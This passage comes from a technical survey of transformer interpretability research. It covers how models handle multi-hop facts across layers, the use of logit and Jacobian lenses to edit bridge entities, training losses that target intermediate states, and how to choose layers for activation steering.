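Back-patching has also helped with information that arrives late for other reasons. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applies it to models that take in images as well as text. The states of image tokens resemble those of the equivalent text only in later layers, after later tokens have read them. Moving these late states back to earlier layers raised accuracy on visual tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32 percent of the accuracy gap with the text versions of the tasks.

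### Why upper layers might lack a fact

The idea that facts can be missing from the upper layers is easier to test in a model whose whole training set is known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. They divided the facts into two groups and trained the model on every fact individually, but the two-hop training questions combined only facts from the first group.

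After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions as long as the second fact came from the first group, whichever group the first fact came from. If the second fact came from the other group, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could state that fact correctly.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by what each half of the stack had to learn. When the prompt names an entity and a relation, the lower layers finish the lookup by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the top reproduced the upper layers' computation almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup, which training on single facts never required.

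Two repairs support this account. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained only layer 5 and above on the missing facts, which they presented as hidden states instead of words. The model then did much better on the questions it had been failing. In the second, they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so the model in effect ran the same four layers twice. The second hop could then use anything the layers had learned for the first, and the model could handle all combinations. Back-patching gives an ordinary model a rough version of this second pass.

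This shows the problem can arise, but not how common it is in large models. The same fact appears in ordinary text in many forms, sometimes as part of a longer chain of facts, so pretraining probably leaves some facts usable in the upper layers. That would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that layers 28 to 31 of Llama 2 7B still help the right answer a little.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

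Models may not always take the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Biran and colleagues' decoding method to questions with up to four hops, in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the first bridge entity became decodable at the subject's last token at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became decodable at the end of the question at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer became decodable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

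Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall likely answers from the whole question's wording, and that attention in the upper layers then selects one. They think back-patching may help by strengthening this early recall. To test whether this recall affects the final answer, they damaged lower-layer states near the end of the question. In GPT-J this did more harm than damaging the subject, but in the stronger Llama 3 it did much less. So in Llama 3 the early answer may be readable but have little effect on the final one.

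The result also depends on which questions Liu and colleagues kept. They required correct answers to each hop, but unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not exclude questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. If a long question ends by asking for an official language, "English" is a good guess at any layer. The inversion means that the bridge entity doesn't always become readable first, but the model may still have used it to find the answer.

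### Texas at two tokens

Zahedi and colleagues edited the bridge entity itself in Gemma-3-4B-it, the 34-layer model in which they had located the handoff for single facts. Following the pattern of the Dallas question, they wrote 46 questions about U.S. cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, for which the bridge entity was a country. The model correctly answered 25 of the U.S. questions and 30 of the others. Most of its wrong answers gave the bridge entity, such as "Florida" for the question about Tampa.

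At the city's token, the right state first appears in the Jacobian lens's top five words at a median of layer 7, and the right country at layer 15. With the logit lens, the medians are layers 22 and 24. Neither lens put a wrong state in the top five there. The right state also becomes readable at the last token, at a median of layer 23 with the Jacobian lens, followed by the capital at layer 27. The state is therefore readable at two tokens, and a lens can't show which one the model uses.

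To find out, Zahedi and colleagues swapped one state for another within the vector. They removed the vector's component along the Jacobian lens's direction for the old word and added four times as much along the direction for the new one. For example, if the vector had 3 units along "Texas", they removed those and added 12 along "California". They counted the swap as a success if the model answered with the new state's capital, in this case Sacramento.

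| Edit | U.S. questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's token (layers 21 and 18) | 92% | 98% |
| Same swap, logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city (Dallas for Oakland) at its own token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token, best layer | 8% | 22% |

The first edit worked as often as replacing the city token's entire hidden state with the one from a prompt about another city. Random edits never worked. When the researchers replaced Texas with California at the last token at layer 25, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento".

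Swapping the state works better than swapping the city, which suggests that the model gets the capital from Texas and not directly from Dallas. For the world questions, the lens had suggested that the model memorized which capital goes with which city, because the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country in 77 percent of cases. The successful swaps show that the model can use the country at that token, but an edit at four times the original strength might override a memorized link the model normally relies on.

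Zahedi and colleagues conclude from the failed swaps that the model doesn't compute the capital from the copy of Texas at the last token. The model may never use that copy for the lookup, or it may be unable to because only nine blocks remain above layer 25 and none of them can turn California into Sacramento, as Biran and colleagues' hypothesis suggests. Putting California at the last token earlier, for example at layer 10, would help distinguish these explanations. A swap can't easily do that, because it adds California in proportion to how much Texas is present, and Texas is not yet readable at that layer.

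When whole states are copied, the handoff comes at layer 25, three layers later than for single facts. Up to layer 24, copying the city's state from the prompt about Oakland changed the answer and copying the last token's state did not. From layer 25 on, the reverse was true. Word order may matter here too, and results from one order may not carry over to the other. "Capital" comes before "Dallas" in the prompt, so the whole request is available at the city's token, and the model could look up Austin there. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model can't do the equivalent lookup at "mother" because "spouse" comes later. Yu and colleagues chose that word order partly for this reason.

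### Finding the reading window

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured when later computation reads information from the bridge. In "The capital of gelato's country of origin is", for example, the phrase "gelato's country of origin" stands for Italy, and the model should represent Italy at the phrase's last token. Shi used one experiment to find where this reading starts and another to find where it ends.

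To find the start, Shi ran the model on a neutral sentence, "This is about Italy", and saved the state at "Italy" at each layer. Shi then replaced the state at the end of the phrase with the saved state from the same layer and let the model continue. If the model still gives the right capital, the injected state arrived in time. The injection is too late once later computation has begun to read the original state.

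To find where the window ends, Shi took questions that the model answered correctly and stopped all later tokens from attending to the end of the phrase from a given layer upwards. The window ends at the lowest layer where this cut can start with at least 90 percent of the answers staying correct. In Qwen2.5-7B, cutting attention from layer 22 upwards left 86 percent of the answers correct, and cutting it from layer 24 upwards left 99 percent correct.

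| Model | Layers | No injection | Injection, best layers | Entity named in the prompt | End of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 6% | 20% (layers 2–10) | 34% | layer 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 3% | 26% (layers 0–10) | 33% | layer 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4% | 20% (layers 6–12) | 22% | layer 26 |

The accuracies are low partly because Shi did not check beforehand whether the model knew the second fact. Even naming the entity outright gave only 22 to 34 percent accuracy. Injection recovered 60 to 90 percent of that accuracy in the lower layers but failed in the late layers.

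The end of the window ranges from 56 percent of the depth in Llama-3-8B to 86 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, so a researcher couldn't apply one model's value to another. Cutting attention from the early layers on removed only 40 to 48 percent of the correct answers, even though no later token could read the end of the phrase above those layers. The model may have got the rest from other words in the phrase or from a memorized shortcut.

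The layer where reading starts is also hard to reconcile with the Gemma results. Copying the city's state still worked at layer 24 of 34, whereas Shi's injections lost their effect above about layer 10 of 28. The models and prompts differ, and the edits also erase different information. The Gemma edit copied a state from a question about Oakland, which already reflected the request for a capital. Shi's injected state came from "This is about Italy" and contained nothing about capitals, so it overwrote whatever the token had gathered about the question. The token has gathered more by the higher layers, so part of the decline after layer 10 may be unrelated to when reading starts.

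### Facts a model can state but not use

Shi mainly asked why models can repeat a newly learned fact but not reason from it, a problem Balesni and colleagues had named the two-hop curse in 2024. Shi fine-tuned three models on false facts from a standard set of test questions, one fact at a time. One such fact was that gelato comes from Portugal. After fine-tuning, the models stated the new fact 97 to 100 percent of the time. But with plain fine-tuning, all three correctly answered only 30 percent of 213 two-hop questions that combined a new first fact with a second one from pretraining. With the original facts, the same models had answered 51 to 54 percent correctly.

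When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, Qwen2.5-7B still said "Rome", the answer for the old country. After learning that a skater is a citizen of Latvia, it said "Latvia" when asked for the official language of her country. In between 25 and 56 percent of the errors, the model gave the new bridge entity like this instead of using it to find the answer.

Fine-tuning rewards the model for producing "Portugal" at the end of a sentence about where gelato was created. It doesn't require the phrase "the country where gelato originated" to represent Portugal in the middle layers when the phrase is part of a longer question. To see whether it did, Shi measured the squared distance between the state at the end of the phrase and the model's ordinary state for the new country, divided by the squared length of the latter. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median rose from 0.70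 before fine-tuning to 0.79 afterwards, so the phrase's state had moved slightly further from the new country's.

Patching gives stronger evidence that this is the cause. In the fine-tuned models, Shi replaced only the state at the end of the phrase, at a layer inside the window, with the original model's state for the new country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 percent to 54–55 percent across several fine-tuning methods. The same edit with the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The model could therefore still do the second lookup, but the input to that lookup was wrong.

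### Training the bridge state directly

If the problem is the state at the end of the phrase, training can target that state. Choose a layer $t$ and a subject $s$, here gelato. Write $b_s$ for the state that the model being trained has at the end of a phrase such as "gelato's country of origin", and $e$ for the original model's state at "Portugal" in "This is about Portugal", both at layer $t$. Shi adds the relative squared distance between the two to the training objective:

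$$L_{\text{read}} = \lVert b_s - e\rVert^2 \,/\, \lVert e\rVert^2$$

This alone might move the same phrase for other foods as well, so a second term holds three other subjects $s'$ of the same relation where the original model had them:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{s'} \lVert b_{s'} - b_{s'}^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2 \,/\, \lVert b_{s'}^{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

The full objective is $L_{\text{LM}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}})$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the words of the new fact and $w=3$. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

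In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on the 213 questions from 30 percent to 71 percent, above the 54 percent the original model scored with its own facts. These figures aren't directly comparable with the patching result, because Shi asked each question both as a sentence to complete and as a direct question, and counted it as correct if either worked. The patching test used only sentences to complete. On sentence completion alone, the trained model scored 63 percent, compared with 54–55 percent for patching and 51 percent for the original model.

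The target that the loss pulls the state towards makes a large difference. Shi tried replacing $e$ with the direction that makes the model output "Portugal", and separately with the word's input embedding. Across the three models, these gave only 22 to 27 percent, less than plain fine-tuning. So the state has to resemble the one the model has at that layer when it reads the name, not just point to the right word.

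### Why layer 24 works for training but not for injection

Shi set $t$ to layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, the end of the reading window, although injecting an entity that late does nothing. The two methods change different parts of the grid. An injection at layer 24 leaves the token's states in layers 0 to 23 unchanged. Later tokens have already read the old country from those states, and by definition they do almost no reading after the window ends.

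Training changes the weights, and because the state at layer 24 is a running sum, a loss on it sends a gradient into every block that has added to it. Shi trained a small set of added weights in all layers. After training, the state at the end of the phrase began moving towards the new country at layer 8. By the time it reached its target at layer 24, later tokens had for many layers been reading a state close to the one for Portugal.

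A target at the start of the window works less well. When Shi matched the states at layer 10, the blocks above partly undid the change, and the distance was back up to 0.56 by layer 24. With the target at layer 24, it stayed at 0.16. Accuracy across the three models was 57 to 59 percent with the early target and 62 to 71 percent with the late one. So a single injection works best at the start of the window, and a training target works best at the end.

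Editing the low layers has a different weakness, which appears when the edited fact is the second hop. AlphaEdit, a method in the same family as ROME, writes a fact into the lower MLPs at the subject's token. When Shi used it to change the first hop, Qwen2.5-7B answered 53 percent of the 213 questions correctly, well above plain fine-tuning. When Shi changed only the second hop in other questions, AlphaEdit succeeded in 6 to 12 percent of them across the three models, compared with 73 to 94 percent for the new loss. The edited MLPs respond to the subject's name in the text. In these questions, the subject of the edited fact is the bridge entity, which the text never names and which the model presumably works out only above the edited layers.

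### How far the results reach

Shi's work is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering one-line questions. A 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results, scoring 78 percent with the new loss and 38 percent with plain fine-tuning. On Balesni and colleagues' test, which links invented people to real places and things, Llama-3-8B rose from 17 to 49 percent. It scored 67 percent when the question named the real item directly.

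The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the output. Under a stricter rule, which rejects answers that also mention the bridge entity or the old answer, the new loss still scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B, but with only 50 percent, compared with 35 percent for the original model and 15 percent for plain fine-tuning. The edit also damages related facts. The edited model recalled only 66 percent of the facts of the same kind that it had known before, compared with 42 percent after plain fine-tuning and 98 percent after AlphaEdit.

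Shi also argues that the same fault limits what models can do with facts from pretraining. For 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, the logit lens ranked the author in Qwen2.5-7B's top ten words in 78 percent of cases at the end of "was written by". At the end of the phrase "the person who wrote" the work, it did so in at most 0.1 percent of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the activation there at layer 8 with the model's ordinary activation for the author raised two-hop accuracy from 27 to 39 percent, so a clearer representation of the author helps. But the 0.1 percent is weak evidence that the author was missing, because in the Dallas questions, edits along the Jacobian lens's direction at layer 21 could already redirect the answer, although the logit lens didn't show the U.S. state until layer 22.

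## Steering: the best layer to read and the best layer to write

Replacing Texas with California inside a model changes one fact, but pushing the residual stream towards something broader, such as joy or flattery, can change the tone or content of a whole answer. Researchers have to choose a layer at which to read the concept's direction and a layer at which to add it. The best layers for the two may differ, because a probe works if the information is easy to extract, whereas a steering vector has to change what the remaining layers do. Researchers still often use one layer for both, the one where a probe detects the concept most accurately.

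### Adding a direction

To find a steering vector, researchers usually collect pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite, and average the difference between their states at layer $\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,\ell}^{+} - h_{i,\ell}^{-}\right)$$

Features that the two texts in a pair share cancel out, and differences that vary from pair to pair mostly average out. While the model generates its answer, the experimenter adds $\alpha v_\ell$ to the state at layer $\ell$, normally at every new token. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model away from the behaviour.

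The same $\alpha$ can be a gentle push at one layer and a violent one at another, because the length of the residual stream vector changes with depth. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of each push as a fraction of the typical state's length at that layer. Another solution is to build the scaling into the write:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

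Here $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one. With $\alpha = 0.12$, steering adds a vector of length 6 to a state of length 50, and a vector of length 24 to a state of length 200.

A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so steering experiments need controls. Raj compared 109 steering settings with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random directions strong enough to disturb unrelated prompts about as much as the real directions did. The real directions moved the probability of the target answer the intended way by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the controls had almost no effect.

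### Steering where the probe reads best

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layer where a probe works best is also the best layer to steer. They used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, which all accept text, audio and images. They studied emotions, which all three kinds of input can express. They trained linear probes on the models' states for audio clips or images, then tested the probes on text. The probe's best layer is therefore the one where an emotion in audio or an image is represented most like the same emotion in text.

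For steering, they computed a direction at each layer by subtracting the average state for neutral samples from the average state for the emotion, then removing the two directions along which all the samples varied most. They added the result at strength $\alpha = 0.12$ while the model answered 30 neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated how likely each answer was to express joy. In Qwen, the probe did best at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers (numbered from 0).

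| Layers where they added joy | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Same test, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 only | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The paper's headline claim is that steering in the middle of the stack is about 26 times as effective as steering where the probe reads best (0.549 versus 0.021), but the two conditions differ in the number of layers as well as their position. Moving a single write from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by about 7, and writing at four layers instead of one multiplies it by another 3.6. Both of these ratios depend on the layer 18 result, whose interval just includes zero. The layer 27 result is so close to zero that dividing by it gives an almost arbitrary number. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.128,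 the top of its interval, the 26-fold gap would shrink to about fourfold.

Writing at four layers also adds more in total. If the four directions were similar and the layers in between didn't change them, the combined push would be almost half the length of the state, compared with 12 percent for a single write. This comparison doesn't test four late layers or a stronger push at layer 18 alone, so it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of amount.

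Later experiments in the same paper better separate the effect of the layers' position from the effect of their number. Wang and colleagues steered at each of the 28 layers alone, with 20 prompts and five random seeds for each setting. Joy worked best at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040). Writes at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27 did almost nothing. Of the 12 pairs of layers they also tested, the strongest were between layers 14 and 22. Since each test holds the number of layers constant, these differences show that position matters. The number of layers also matters, because the best single layer had only about a third of the four-layer effect on joy. In 8 of the 12 pairs, writing joy at both layers had a larger effect than the two separate effects added together.

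Layer 27 is an extreme place to write, however, because it is Qwen's last block. The edit appears to change that block's output. If so, only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it, and no later block can process the emotion further. Phi-4 is a fairer test because six blocks remain above the layer where probing worked best, and steering still worked best ten layers below that layer.

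The probe's accuracy is also fairly flat across the layers near its peak. In Qwen, it had reached 95 percent of its maximum by layer 20, the layer where steering worked best overall at this strength. Choosing the lowest layer with nearly maximal accuracy, instead of the most accurate layer, would have identified the best layer for steering this model.

### Is there a universal steering layer?

The results for the three models look like this, with depth running from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last:

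| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two curves | Joy, four middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 | +0.549 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 | +0.415 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 | +0.022 |

The best layers for probing are spread over most of the stack, whereas the best layers for steering all fall between 0.48 and 0.74 of the model's depth. Wang and colleagues call this band an architectural invariant and recommend steering there. Three models are too few to support that claim, because three layers picked at random would all fall within a band that narrow about one time in six.

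MiniCPM further weakens the claim because its order is reversed, with the probe peaking nine layers below steering. Writing joy at four of its middle layers also had no clear effect (the interval runs from −0.064 to 0.122), so its best steering layer may be the highest point of a curve that is mostly noise. The paper treats MiniCPM as a boundary case.

Raj's results don't fit a universal band either. Raj looked for the best steering layer for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the best layers were at 0.35 to 0.52 of the depth, mostly below Wang and colleagues' band. In Qwen2.5 they were at 0.63 to 0.70. Qwen2.5-Omni, which is based on Qwen2.5, also had the latest steering layer of the three multimodal models, so the best depth may depend more on the model family than on anything common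 to all transformers. The behaviour made less difference than the model, and in Llama 2, for example, all seven worked best at layers 11 to 13.

Layers where the probe did better also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count probing and steering as separate if the correlation was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models the peaks were that far apart, but the correlation was above 0.30. A probe may therefore help rule out regions of the stack that steer poorly, even if its peak is a bad place to write.

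### Two directions for the same word

The direction matters as well as the layer, and the best direction depends on what the write is meant to do. Zahedi and colleagues compared two directions for a word $w$ in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. The logit-lens direction is $u_w$, the word's row in the unembedding matrix. The Jacobian-lens direction is $J_\ell^\top u_w$, the direction in which a small change at layer $\ell$ most raises the word's score on average.

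They used both directions for two kinds of edit. A push adds a vector to the state at the last token, equal in length to that state, to make the model output a chosen word such as "Tokyo". A swap replaces France with Japan at the country's token, and the model must then compute "Tokyo" from the new country. Each prompt contained five examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital or a product's maker, followed by a new item.

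| Edit | Logit-lens direction | Jacobian-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Push the last token towards a word: first layer where this works for 90% of items | 6 to 8, depending on the task | 22 to 30 |
| Swap a country at its own token, layer 20 | 2% succeed | 73% |
| Swap a product at its own token, layer 21 | 16% | 45% |
| Swap a word to be translated or turned into its opposite, best layer | 6–7% | 0–1% |

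At layers 7 to 9, the logit-lens push succeeded every time, while the Jacobian-lens push succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. For countries, the logit-lens swap succeeded in at most 6 percent of cases at any layer.

The explanation Zahedi and colleagues give is that the logit-lens direction represents a word as an output, while the Jacobian-lens direction represents what the upper layers usually turn into that word. A simplified model makes this clearer. Suppose the residual stream carries any small change $\delta$ straight to the top, and the blocks above also respond to a separate direction $r$ by writing $u$, the output direction for the word. If $g$ is the strength of that response, the state at the top changes by

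$$\delta + g\,(r^\top\delta)\,u$$

The Jacobian is then $J = I + g\,u r^\top$. If $u$ and $r$ have length one and are perpendicular, the Jacobian-lens direction is

$$J^\top u = u + g\,r$$

With $g = 3$, the cosine between this direction and $u$ is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. In Gemma, the average cosine between the two directions for a word was 0.31 at layer 20. It was 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.79 at layer 33, so the directions are almost unrelated in the lower layers and similar near the top.

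In this simplified model, a push along $u$ at the last token raises the word's score even if the blocks above do nothing. Only about a third of the length of a push along $u + 3r$ is along $u$, and the rest helps only if the blocks respond to $r$ at that token. The blocks in the real model may not respond, because part of the average Jacobian comes from effects on later tokens, and the last token has none after it. The Jacobian also describes only small changes, and a push as long as the state is far larger.

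At the country's token, the edit has to change what later tokens read, which in the simplified model is $r$. A swap along the logit-lens directions leaves $r$ unchanged, so later tokens still read France. A swap along the Jacobian-lens directions changes $r$ with a small edit. The Jacobian-lens swaps moved the state by only 1 to 5 percent of its length. In a separate set of 20 pairs per task, they had 79 percent of the effect of copying the whole state on the country task and 62 percent on the product task.

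Reading and writing are more closely linked here than in the emotion experiments. A Jacobian-lens swap has to come before the handoff, at a layer where the lens can already read the word at its own token. Country names have many such layers, but words with many meanings usually have none. Out of 100 pairs in the antonym task, the only successful swap replaced "undue" with "rural" and produced "urban", and it worked only at layers 18 to 20. Below layer 18, the lens can't yet read the word, and from layer 21 on the edit comes too late. Copying the whole state still worked for 80 percent of antonyms, so later tokens could get the word from the state even though the lens had no usable direction for it.

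Unlike an ordinary probe, the Jacobian lens reads along directions that the upper layers respond to, at least on average. This makes it a better guide to writing, but the evidence comes mainly from one small model. A pilot with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed the same difference, with country swaps succeeding 90 percent of the time using the Jacobian lens and 23 percent using the logit lens.

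### Early writes and late writes

Many layers can build on a write made near the bottom of the stack. For example, they can turn a push towards joy into a cheerful topic before the model selects words. But each of those layers can also weaken the push or turn it into something else. Fewer layers can alter a write made near the top, but it can do little beyond favouring particular words.

Wang and colleagues tried to express part of this in a formula, where $p_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $\ell_{\max}$ is the number of the last layer:

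$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\; p_\ell - \theta)\times\max(0,\; \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau)$$

The first factor requires the model to represent the concept clearly enough at that layer, and the second requires enough layers above it. With $\theta$ and $\tau$ fitted separately for each model, the formula gave exactly the right peak for Qwen and missed Phi-4's by one layer. This is an easy test to pass, since two parameters are adjusted to match one layer. For Phi-4, the fitted value $\tau = 14$ makes the predicted effect zero from layer 17 on, so the predicted peak could hardly have been far above the true one at layer 15. Even with both parameters fitted, the formula put MiniCPM's peak at layer 10 instead of 19.

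The formula also leaves out correction by later layers, because in the formula extra layers above the write can only help. Steering at layers 0 to 5 of Qwen did almost nothing although more than 20 blocks remained, so something must weaken early writes. Later blocks may damp or transform the push, as they do with much of what earlier layers write. Alternatively, the direction itself may be poor. Wang and colleagues computed a new direction at each layer, and at layer 3 the model may not yet represent joy in a form that a difference of averages can capture. Adding the direction from layer 18 at layer 3 would help distinguish these explanations, although later layers might not respond to it there.

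### Resistance to steering

A model can also recover from steering after it has begun to answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation, although the steering was still active.

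Such recoveries are rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers, and in 3.8 percent the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models improved in this way less than 1 percent of the time. In 7,892 answers without steering, no model restarted. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that returned to the topic without saying so. Restarts were most common just below the steering strength normally used in the experiments. Stronger steering made the text repetitive.

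The restart seems to come mostly from the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it tried to correct itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, and about 95 percent of those attempts succeeded. The steered model tried only 2 to 3 percent of the time and succeeded in about half of those attempts. Off-topic words are therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering seems to make correction harder. The model recovers this way through the tokens it emits, which re-enter at the bottom of the stack, so upper layers don't have to cancel the vector within a single pass.

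The text does not fully explain what happens afterwards. Once a steered model had corrected itself, its answer improved about twice as much as when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched answers. Setting them to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, though some of these features may only track the phrasing of a correction. Models can sometimes also name an injected concept, but the researchers did not ask them to in these tests.

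These results don't show how resistance depends on the write layer, because McKenzie and colleagues used only one layer per model. They wrote at layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, or 41 percent of the depth, and at 48 to 62 percent in the other models. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, had 47 layers above the write, compared with 13 in Llama-3.1-8B. They say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training, and the models also differ in write depth.

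### Reading a direction in one place and writing it in another

For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 but added them at layer 33, because this gave better results. A direction can evidently remain useful 17 layers earlier than the one it came from.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) chose the reading and writing layers separately. They tried many combinations of reading layer, writing layer and strength in three models and kept the best score for each source of states. The target behaviours ranged from mentioning cats to answering with lots of emoji. The choice of which token to read made the largest difference. Directions from the last token of a prompt, just before the answer, steered successfully 47.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 19.8 percent for directions averaged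 over an answer that already showed the behaviour, without the prompt.

The style of a text full of emoji is easy to detect, but the states at those tokens partly record what the model has just read. The state at the end of the prompt has to prepare what comes next, and Ye and colleagues argue that this preparation makes a direction useful for steering. Averages over the prompt and answer together did nearly as well, at 42.6 percent, apparently in part because they contained the direction obtained just before the answer. Removing that direction from the averages lowered success in Qwen2.5-7B from 52.7 to 33.4 percent.

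Subtracting the state for the same final question, without the instructions and examples that call for the behaviour, improved the pre-answer states further. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate to 86 percent, from 60 percent with an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples. This result may help explain the mismatch between probes and steering, because Wang and colleagues averaged each sample's states over all its tokens. That average suits a probe that has to recognize an emotion but may not give the best direction for producing one.

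### Choosing a layer without trying them all

The most direct way to choose a layer is to try them all, but this takes many trials. Raj tested every layer with a positive and a negative push, then tried eight strengths at each of nine layers around the best one, for a total of more than a hundred settings per behaviour. Newer methods are meant to predict good layers from the geometry of existing examples.

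Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, look for layers where the examples agree about the direction. Their method, GRACE, takes 500 contrasting examples of a concept and computes the difference vector for each at the last prompt token. It then scores a layer by the average cosine between all pairs of differences:

$$A(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat v_{i,\ell}^{\top}\,\hat v_{j,\ell}$$

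An automatic search then tries different strengths at only the 15 best layers. Across 20 concepts and three models, this needed an average of 8.2 trials to get within 5 percent of the best result, compared with 13.7 for a search over all layers. The final result hardly changed. Searching another sensible subset, such as the middle 15 layers, might give some of the same reduction.

The restriction noticeably lowered scores for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. Most of these failures occurred where agreement between examples peaked at different layers before the answer than during it. GRACE chooses its layers from states before the answer but takes its steering vectors from states during the answer, so it can choose the wrong layers when the peaks differ. Robertson and colleagues suggest a wider search in those cases. They also found that some concepts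 take longer to tune because their direction changes from one question to another, which no choice of layer can fully fix.

TopoSteer, from Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, works almost the other way round. It rescales the states at each layer, treats the examples' difference vectors as points, and measures the shortest network of lines that connects them all. It then steers at the layer with the longest network, where the differences are most spread out. A second version first scales every difference to length one, so that only directions count. The tests covered six personality traits in five models, using questions with a yes-or-no answer. This table gives the probability of the answer that fits the trait when steering at one layer:

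| How they chose the layer | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64.3% | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| At random | 63.9% | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| Best separation of the two classes | 61.1% | 79.7% | 76.5% |
| LayerNavigator (separation plus agreement) | 64.3% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 64.9% | 83.4% | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 71.8% | 82.7% | 79.2% |

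Choosing the layer that best separates the two classes is similar to choosing by probe accuracy. On average it did no better than choosing a layer at random, and in Qwen2.5-3B it did worse than no steering. The evidence for TopoSteer is less clear, because most of the lead held by its directions-only version comes from that same model. Over the other four models, that version ties with LayerNavigator, an earlier method, at about 81 percent.

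The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. So at layers where the differences agree, the points tend to lie close together. GRACE favours these layers, while TopoSteer's directions-only version avoids them. Both can't be good general rules for the same task, but the two were tested differently. GRACE's tests scored free-form answers and searched for the best strength, whereas Nguyen and colleagues scored a single yes-or-no answer and kept $\alpha$ fixed. With $\alpha$ fixed, the strength of the push relative to the state also differed between their layers.

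The yes-or-no answer format may explain their most surprising result. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering at layers 33 to 35, the top layers, scored 84.9 percent, while steering at layers 21 to 23, which LayerNavigator chose, scored 51.6 percent. A late write can directly shift the balance between "yes" and "no", much as the logit-lens push does, which helps if the model favors one of them too much. "Yes" was the fitting answer in half of the examples used to find the direction. If the test questions were similar, always giving the same answer would score about 50 percent, so the middle-layer write may have disrupted the model's judgment instead of merely failing to steer it. Either way, a rule of always steering in the middle would have missed the better layers.

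Testing layers still worked better than predicting them, at least in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. They also ran W2S-Multi, which learns from trial runs which layers suit each input. Averaged over writes at one, two and three layers, it scored 81.3 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for TopoSteer. It took 15.9 minutes for all six traits, compared with 8.4 minutes for TopoSteer.

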